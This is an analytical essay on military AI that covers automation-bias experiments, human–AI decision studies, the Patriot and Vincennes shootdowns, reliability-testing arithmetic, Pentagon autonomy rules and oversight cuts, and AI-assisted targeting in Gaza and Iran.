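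It is also unclear why the cadets resisted bad advice better. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and AI training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their statistical model gives little support to AI knowledge as the explanation, because neither AI background nor practice accuracy predicted who would follow wrong advice once the model accounted for each person's group. The groups also differed in nationality, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. As future officers, the cadets may have taken an aircraft identification test more seriously than civilians answering a pollster's survey.

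The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described their adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. For the matched civilians, the description of testing hardly mattered either.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The habit is sensible if the description is true. In the experiment, though, the researchers set the accuracy of the advice separately from the description, so "extensively tested" advisers were right no more often than the others. Participants could not discover this because they received no feedback after the practice rounds. Officers with the same habit would benefit from honest test results, but a contractor's inflated claims could mislead them just as easily.

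### Labels that made no detectable difference

The 81 Australian trainee officers in the experiment by Dobos and colleagues had a more lifelike task. Each played a gunner with a remote-controlled weapon, protecting soldiers 500 metres away. In each of 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger approached, and the trainee either clicked the mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. Some clips showed boxes and labels like those object-recognition software produces. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' choices.

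Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, especially after hearing that the labels might be wrong. But in one of the two series of clips, their own judgement was often wrong. They were far less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply about 93 per cent correct choices for the rifle and 29 per cent for the camera in the sharper footage, which would mean that the trainees shot most of the people holding cameras. Correct labels apparently did not prevent many of these errors, although they might have.

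The experiment had 81 participants, so it could have missed a real effect. The estimated effect of correct labels in that same footage was zero, but within the margin of error, they could have raised the odds of a correct choice by about half or cut them by about a third. Effects of that size would matter to an army that makes thousands of such decisions.

The trainees could also see the stranger for themselves. An officer using a decision-support system may see little beyond the system's own summary, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn is hard to verify independently under time pressure. People probably rely on advice more when they can't judge for themselves. In the nine-country study, participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Participants also changed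 their answers more often when the images were harder. That reliance could be dangerous in combat, because smoke or camouflage that hides a target from an officer may also make the software less reliable.

### Whether the combination beats its better half

In civilian research, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

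People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, letting people make the final decision usually lowered performance below what the AI achieved by itself.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which an AI was 73 per cent accurate on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were only 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. The pairing probably worked better on birds because people who know a subject well also know when to overrule the machine.

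More recent AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), their follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone drew on 420 papers, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

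Even when software identifies targets better than officers do, an army may have good reason to keep human reviewers. In the invented example, the program alone makes 900 correct decisions out of 1,000. The strong reviewers throw out 90 good targets but also cut the number of wrong targets from 100 to 20, which leaves 890 correct decisions. The combination is less accurate than the software alone, but an army that considers a wrongful strike much worse than a missed target should still keep the reviewers.

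Average scores can also hide how people perform when the AI fails. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests in healthcare and other fields where experts often struggled to recognise and recover from AI mistakes. In these tests, AI help made people's performance slightly better or much worse. A military reviewer is there mainly for cases where the AI is wrong, so a good average score is weak evidence that the review works.

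### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

Armed forces had to decide how far to trust automated classification long before modern AI. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both use radar to track aircraft and missiles, classify them and guide interceptors, with or without a person approving each launch. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two because the services taught their crews opposite habits. The Army preferred to run Patriot automatically, while the Navy had several sailors work on identifying each radar track and warned them that parts of the system could fail.

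On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

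A second Patriot shootdown killed Nathan White, an American pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, The Register (2004) reported. Two of the war's 11 Patriot launches hit allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

Hawley's point about overtrust is fair, but it only partly explains the loss of the Tornado. The battery had sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without the aircrew's knowledge. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew couldn't see the wider air traffic. The software's definition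 of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. Even a more sceptical battery crew would have had little evidence against the machine's classification.

The crew of the USS Vincennes had correct information in 1988 but did not use it. They reported that the Iranian airliner was descending when the ship's Aegis system showed it climbing. The cruiser was already fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

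The 2026 paper on the West Point cadets says that the crew rejected a correct output, but the 2024 comparison of Patriot and Aegis, which has the same lead author, says that they did not seem to recognise the information. The 2024 description fits the Navy's investigation better, because the investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data unconsciously. More trust in the system would not have helped sailors who misread its display.

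The Patriot and Vincennes crews both needed a quick way to check the threat they believed they faced against separate evidence, such as a shared air picture for the Patriot battery and a clear altitude trend for the Vincennes. A general instruction to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado without helping the airliner, and an instruction to trust them more could have made further Patriot accidents more likely.

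### What training and interface design can change

Training can reduce some errors. In a 2000 experiment on simulated flight tasks, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people who had learned about automation bias were less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the machine, but just as likely as others to miss a problem it had failed to flag. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error. The West Point experiment measured only the first kind, so it can't show whether cadets would notice an omission, such as a school the software had left off the map.

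In a related experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer such errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy. This lends some support to Rosen and Anderson-Samways' proposal that the US military name one person as accountable for each engagement that relies on AI-generated targets. Naming someone would help only if that person had the time and evidence to do the job properly.

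Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. People also liked these interfaces less, which suggests that military software should not be judged by how much its users like it.

The first meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed its 74 papers according to whether participants were told the correct answer after each decision. With explanations but no such feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With explanations and feedback, they did better than either alone, by 0.30, though this estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with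 no gain. Only ten of the papers provided feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Still, it makes sense that people learn when to believe an explanation by finding out when it was wrong.

The 2026 follow-up links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. It also finds better results when people and AI handle different parts of a task, although both findings are exploratory. In a military setting, software might search thousands of images for vehicles while analysts use other intelligence to identify the occupants.

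Combat rarely provides the feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend, but exercises and planted test cases can. Some airport X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons into the stream of luggage and immediately tell screeners whether they caught them. An army could similarly add known false targets to its reviewers' queue, with safeguards to keep them from reaching a weapon. Reviewers would get practice at rejecting targets, and commanders would learn what share of the false ones reviewers catch.

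### How far cadets stand in for operators

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military personnel in their nine-country study because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ on such a simple task. But in the later West Point results, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as similar civilians. It would be risky to assume that combat crews behave like cadets.

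Several features of the experiments make over-reliance less likely than in a war. The cadets saw each aircraft and committed to an answer before any advice arrived, which is one of the safeguards that Buçinca and colleagues tested. The survey took about 12 minutes, nobody ordered the cadets to work faster, and a wrong answer had no consequences. The Patriot crew, by contrast, believed a missile was heading for them and that they might die if they hesitated.

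The military experiments are evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically follow a computer's advice. The Australian trainees ignored the computer's labels, and "Black Box Warfare", which tested Israeli military personnel, found no automation bias. But an organisation can create over-reliance in people who don't start with it, as the Army did with its Patriot crews. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures that require too much trust in an algorithm could cause harm even if individual operators showed no bias.

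Long experience with a good system may have a similar effect, which a short survey can't reproduce. At West Point, the AI advice was wrong in about half of the rounds, while an operator might use a real system for weeks without seeing it fail. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software could therefore make human reviewers less careful. In the invented example, reviewers rejected 80 per cent of 100 wrong targets, so 20 got through. If engineers halved the number of wrong targets to 50, but reviewers relaxed and rejected only 30 per cent of them, 35 would get through.

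## Testing and reliability engineering

Human reviewers miss some of a program's errors, so the program's error rate matters. Engineers have long made aircraft and missiles safer by deciding in advance how often a system may fail, then collecting evidence that it fails less often than that. This method works for some military AI, but it works badly when software has to interpret a scene that an enemy is trying to disguise. It also depends on testers who have the time and authority to delay a weapon, and the United States has sharply cut the number of testers since 2025.

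### From specification to monitoring

Engineers begin by specifying what a system must do, under which conditions, and how often it may fail. A fuse, for example, might have to work between −30 and 50 °C and fail no more than once in 1,000 uses. They also list the hazards, rate each by severity and probability, and try to design out the worst.

Nobody can write an equally exact requirement for "recognise a missile launcher", which is why developers use machine learning for such tasks. The training photographs then serve as part of the specification, so a gap in the photographs becomes a gap in the requirements. The requirements for the classifier in the earlier example omitted tractors in snow because its developers had no pictures of them, not because anyone chose to exclude them.

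Testers check the components, then the whole system. In the last stage, called operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the system in conditions meant to resemble combat. With conventional hardware, testers can use physics to predict performance between the conditions they tested. A rocket motor that fires properly at −30 and at 50 °C will almost certainly fire at 20. Testers can't assume the same of neural networks, because a network can classify two photographs correctly and still misclassify a third that looks to a person like a blend of the two.

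A senior official then compares the evidence with the requirements and decides whether forces may use the system. For a machine learning system, the evidence covers one version of the software in conditions like those of the tests. An official who approves a classifier for "reconnaissance" in general also approves it for places and seasons in which nobody tested it.

Monitoring continues after approval. Inspections can usually catch worn hardware, but a classifier's error rate can rise without any wear, for example because the enemy has repainted its trucks. Retraining the network may fix that fault and introduce another, so testers need to repeat the old tests after each update. An army that updates its drones every week can't repeat months of field trials each time, so it has to rely mostly on simulations and recorded scenes. These are quick to run but contain only situations that somebody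 thought to include.

### How many trials a failure rate requires

If a system fails with probability p each time it is used, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, they need roughly 3/p trials when p is small.

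| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

Running this many trials quickly becomes unaffordable. If each trial destroys a $20,000 drone, 3,000 trials cost $60 million and 300,000 cost $6 billion. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars caused no more deaths per mile than American drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12 years of driving day and night.

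Testing a classifier on stored photographs is far cheaper, so 300,000 trials may be feasible, but the trials have to be independent. A drone video that shows the same truck in 300 frames is much closer to one trial than to 300.

Engineers often combine components to avoid enormous test programmes. If two sensors each miss a fault once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, both will miss it once in a million times. Testers can then run a few thousand trials on each sensor instead of three million on the pair. But the failures may not be independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write separate versions of the same program and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Two neural networks trained on similar photographs are likely to have the same problem.

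### When the battlefield differs from the test

The 3/p rule also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of how forces will use the system. Suppose a classifier passes 3,000 trials without an error, but only 150 of them took place in snow. The result supports an overall failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but only a rate below 1 in 50 for snow. If the army then fights a winter campaign in which half of the scenes are snowy, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100 without contradicting the test.

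Defense One reported in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right only about 25 per cent of the time when the Air Force tried it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. Developers had trained it on data from one sensor that viewed a missile at an oblique angle. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was "confidently wrong", since its estimate of its own accuracy was about 90 per cent. Older weapons without AI, including Israel's M85 cluster bomblet, have also done much worse in combat than in tests.

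An enemy, unlike snow or viewing angles, changes to defeat the software. In the 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes a test in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect approaching US Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. The robot had learned to recognise people walking, so it missed two Marines who somersaulted for 300 metres, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who dressed up as a fir tree.

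Random testing does little to reveal rare weaknesses that an enemy can exploit. Suppose a classifier fails only on vehicles with a particular pattern of stripes, which appears in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary scenes. It would very probably pass 3,000 random trials. An enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on every truck, and the failure rate would rise to nearly 100 per cent with no change to the software.

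Researchers have deliberately produced failures of this kind. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier in a moving car misread it in about 85 per cent of video frames. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program was a poor player by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by exploiting a weakness that KataGo's many victories over strong opponents had not revealed.

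Armies can and should hire people to attack their own systems and look for weaknesses. But this work has no equivalent of the 3/p rule, by which 3/p trials without a failure show with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. If a team spends a month trying to fool a classifier and fails, nobody can calculate the chance that a better-funded enemy will fail too. Testing is more conclusive when the army also limits where and when the weapon may operate, for example to open sea in daylight, because testers then have fewer conditions to cover and the enemy has fewer opportunities for deception.

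### Automatic ground collision avoidance

One American safety system has measurably saved lives. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or distracted, or because they have fainted in a hard turn. A cockpit warning can't help a pilot who is unconscious. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, attributed about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of pilot deaths in the aircraft to such crashes.

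In 2014 the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency climb, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the software rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and avoiding collisions third.

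In 2016, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System pulled up an F-16 that was diving towards the Arizona desert after its student pilot fainted. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. That figure is more convincing than most claims about military safety, because flight data record where each aircraft was heading when the software took over.

Keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground was a much easier problem than identifying a target. Mountains do not move and are not camouflaged, so the engineers could map them in advance. The laws of motion predict an aircraft's path well, and the software could calculate it without machine learning. Everyone agrees that the aircraft should not hit the ground, whereas experts may disagree about whether a man in a photograph is a combatant. The software also intervenes only when a crash is seconds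 away, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. In the Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, false alarms led crews to fire at friendly aircraft.

Some military uses of AI, such as predicting when an engine part will fail or landing a damaged drone, resemble collision avoidance more than targeting. Reliability engineering can probably reduce accidents in these uses without a treaty. But one system's record on fighter jets is weak evidence about weapons that have to tell a soldier from a farmer.

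### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on testing autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what levels are appropriate. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

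Its testing requirements are demanding on paper. Each weapon must undergo realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries", the condition that random trials handle worst. It must stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, break off the attack or request more input from the operator. The relevant personnel must be able to explain the technology. After fielding, the armed services must watch for changes in the software or the surroundings that require new tests.

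Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before forces receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires both reviews again. The main exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews for urgent military need.

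The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires one under secretary to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The same official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that is not AI. For the AI, the official must oversee turning the Pentagon's ethical principles into testable requirements, which is much harder. Without a maximum failure rate, testers cannot say how many trials are enough, though there may be good reasons to set different limits for a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts tanks.

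Outsiders also can't easily tell how strictly officials apply the rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

Decision-support systems fall largely outside the directive, which excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Target-recognition software built into a missile is covered, but a program that ranks buildings for a staff officer may not be, even if the officer approves nearly everything it recommends. A bad recommendation can kill the same people as a badly aimed drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the rules should treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would bring much of the recommendation software under the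 directive's testing rules.

The directive may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, controllable AI and standard testing methods. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there appears to have been no public report of a revised version by early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one quietly.

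A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a hurried revision (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians, and that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces. He also asked how the new rules would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems. By contrast, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the update as a welcome chance to tighten the directive's terms. A Senate panel has meanwhile approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

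### Fewer testers and faster fielding

The armed services test weapons that they also want to buy, so Congress created an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983. This followed scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. Under Directive 3000.09, DOT&E approves the operational test plans of major programmes and any others on its oversight list.

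In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support. Some of those posts were already vacant, and Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) puts the staff before the cuts at 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

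The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests and that the remaining staff had to take on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that one of the gaps was in electronic warfare. This matters for autonomous weapons because jamming is one of the most likely reasons for a drone to lose contact with its operator.

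The oversight list also became shorter, although accounts of the numbers differ. In an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), members of both armed services committees wrote that it fell from 265 programmes to 173. Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the cuts. The letter's figures fit better with GAO's finding that about 90 programmes came off the list. Some of those had been cancelled or merged, so not every removal left a weapon without independent oversight.

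Fast-track programmes receive the least independent scrutiny. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes in the "middle tier", a simplified route for fielding weapons quickly. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing on every route, but when DOT&E does not oversee a programme, the service that wants the weapon also judges whether it has passed.

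DOT&E's acting head, Carroll Quade, wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had continued to ensure adequate testing. Outsiders will find that hard to check because, according to the congressional letter, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. GAO's findings concern capacity and risk and do not identify a weapon that failed because of the cuts. Such a failure might take years to appear and would be hard to trace to the loss of testers.

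The Pentagon's specialist oversight of AI is also limited. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, draws on a survey of officials on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division responsible for teaching the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, although monitoring is easier to build in early than to add later.

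In a January speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That could be true in a war that the United States would otherwise lose. It is a weaker argument for cutting DOT&E, because a weapon that fails against jamming doesn't help an army win.

### Whether "AI safety" is displacing safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have replaced established engineering terms for risk with vaguer ones, which makes it easier to put unproven systems into military use. They call this "safety revisionism".

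In safety engineering, a system is safe if it is sufficiently unlikely to harm people or its surroundings. Someone has to define "sufficiently" before testing begins. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target of 0.01. He thought technical experts should estimate the risks and elected governments should decide which to accept.

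AI developers often use "safety" to mean something other than reliability, such as whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. A model could refuse every time and still mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. The term "safety case" can also mislead. Traditionally, it is an argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A general-purpose language model has no single use, so a safety case for one may establish much less. An official who doesn't know the difference could accept the two as equivalent.

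The argument is persuasive about thresholds. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor Trump's June memorandum sets a maximum failure rate, although the memorandum defines reliability much as an engineer would, as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". The Pentagon has also changed what it means by "Responsible AI". The term previously stood for principles that included reliability and human responsibility, but according to GAO, a strategy issued in January 2026 specified that it meant using models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses.

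It is less clear that AI safety researchers are to blame. The Pentagon wrote the January strategy, and Hegseth justified the cuts to DOT&E by citing the need for speed and savings. Traditional methods also have gaps. Engineers who certify aircraft software trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network. Some AI safety research, including attacks on image classifiers, finds faults that older methods would miss. Khlaaf and Myers West would reply that a system isn't ready for military use if engineers cannot assess it to the usual standard, which is a reasonable default for weapons.

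They also reject average human performance as a standard for AI, because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to approve a classifier merely because it beats a tired analyst on average. But whether a weapon reduces harm depends on what soldiers would do without it, so testers need to compare it with human performance as well as with a fixed limit.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

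In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed who decides whether AI is reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based the second exception largely on reliability. In a statement on 26 February, he wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He acknowledged that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the technology more reliable.

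The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no wish to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and did not argue that Claude was reliable enough for them. The Pentagon objected that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions, and that Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardise missions. When Anthropic refused to give way, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk, so the company went to court.

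Both sides had a point. A developer knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and loses control over the consequences once the model is inside a weapon. But a company that can restrict a model's use can misjudge military needs, and voters did not choose it to make those decisions. Trump's June memorandum strongly favored the government's position. It instructs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they rely on without the government's approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy.

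That makes the government's own testing more important, because it removes a check that suppliers might otherwise provide. Neither Amodei nor Parnell gave a failure rate or threshold that would have settled the matter. Models have improved considerably since February, but high scores in mathematics or programming cannot show how often a model would misidentify a vehicle under jamming. Testers would have to measure that on the weapon itself. Anthropic's exception did not cover decision support, so Claude could continue ranking targets in Maven even under the company's terms.

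## Risks that remain when systems work as designed

Military AI could increase harm even if the software hardly ever mistakes a tractor for a launcher, officers can check the evidence behind each recommendation, and testers have shown that failures are rare. An army that finds lawful targets faster may attack many more of them, and two rivals that can see and strike faster may have less time to avoid a war that neither wants.

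### More targets, all of them lawful

The laws of war forbid some attacks, such as those aimed at civilians, but they don't oblige an army to attack every lawful target it finds. Armies have usually attacked far fewer lawful targets than they could have, sometimes because commanders had moral objections or saw little to gain, and sometimes because they lacked the analysts to find more.

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that decision-support systems weaken this restraint. Once software finds targets quickly, an army can come closer to using all the force the law permits. Destruction could then increase greatly even if every attack is lawful.

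To illustrate the change in pace, Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who identify 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Suppose the analysts are wrong about 10 per cent of their targets and the system about 2 per cent, the army attacks every target, and every two strikes on lawful targets kill one bystander. The error and death rates are hypothetical and don't come from Shereshevsky.

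| | Human analysts | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in a year | 100 | 18,250 |
| Wrong targets | 10 | 365 |
| Lawful targets | 90 | 17,885 |
| Bystanders killed in strikes on lawful targets | 45 | about 8,940 |

The system is five times as accurate as the analysts but produces more than 36 times as many wrong targets. To keep the number of wrong targets at ten, engineers would have to cut the system's error rate to about 1 in 1,800, and testers would need about 5,500 failure-free trials to demonstrate that rate.

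The deaths in the last row of the table are the bigger problem, because they follow from correct recommendations. The law permits bystander deaths that are not excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. It applies this test to each attack separately, so all 17,885 attacks could pass. A good explanation would help an officer confirm that each target was lawful, but it wouldn't reduce the number of targets.

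The imagined pace of targeting is realistic. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's military until early 2023, said in an interview that year that a targeting program had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. Israel attacked about half of them. Before that, he said, the military had found about 50 targets a year in Gaza.

Still, an army may not be able to strike every target on its list. Few armies could keep up 50 strikes a day for a year, and some would run out of bombs or targets first. Armies have also destroyed cities without AI, as Russia did in Grozny in 1999 and 2000. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, and that armies in bitter urban wars might cause as much destruction without the software. The argument probably matters most where finding the enemy is the main difficulty, as in a campaign against fighters hiding in a city, and less in an artillery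 war where both sides know where the trenches are and are short of shells.

Shereshevsky's proposed remedies include stricter law. States could presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Engineers could build such a limit into the software, but a commander who can change the settings could remove it. A strict limit might also encourage defenders to hide among civilians.

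In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of combat better than people do. They think it is worth protecting a soldier's ability to decide not to shoot when shooting would be lawful. Better engineering doesn't answer this objection, though it may not persuade someone who cares only about the number of deaths.

### What is known about Gaza and Iran

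Israel's military has said that it uses software to produce targets quickly in Gaza. Its use of Lavender, a program that scores how likely a person is to be a militant, is disputed. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that the army knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, and that they often spent only 20 seconds on each. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

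The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) repeats the 20-second figure. But Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think that the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders chose to accept. This would make better software less likely to solve the problem, because a commander who lowers the required score gets more targets, and more wrong ones, from a program that works as designed.

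Nobody outside the military knows how many strikes in Gaza began with an AI recommendation, so the software's share of the destruction is unknown. Legal scholars have had to work from press accounts, as Wolf (2025) does in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*.

American use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran is better documented. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The research site Vision of Humanity cites US Central Command's counts of 1,000 targets struck on the first day, 28 February, and more than 13,000 by 9 April, an average of over 300 a day.

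AI's contribution to this pace is harder to determine. The Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw cites a Washington Post report that Maven's capacity rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000 after engineers added language models. That figure measures how many targets the software can process, not how many the military struck. American planners had also studied Iran for decades and presumably had many targets ready.

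On the first day of the war, an American missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iran reported at least 168. Most of the dead were children. Press accounts of the American investigation agree that the military used outdated intelligence that identified the school as part of the base. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the relevant databases were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, the Californian broadcaster KEYT reported, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

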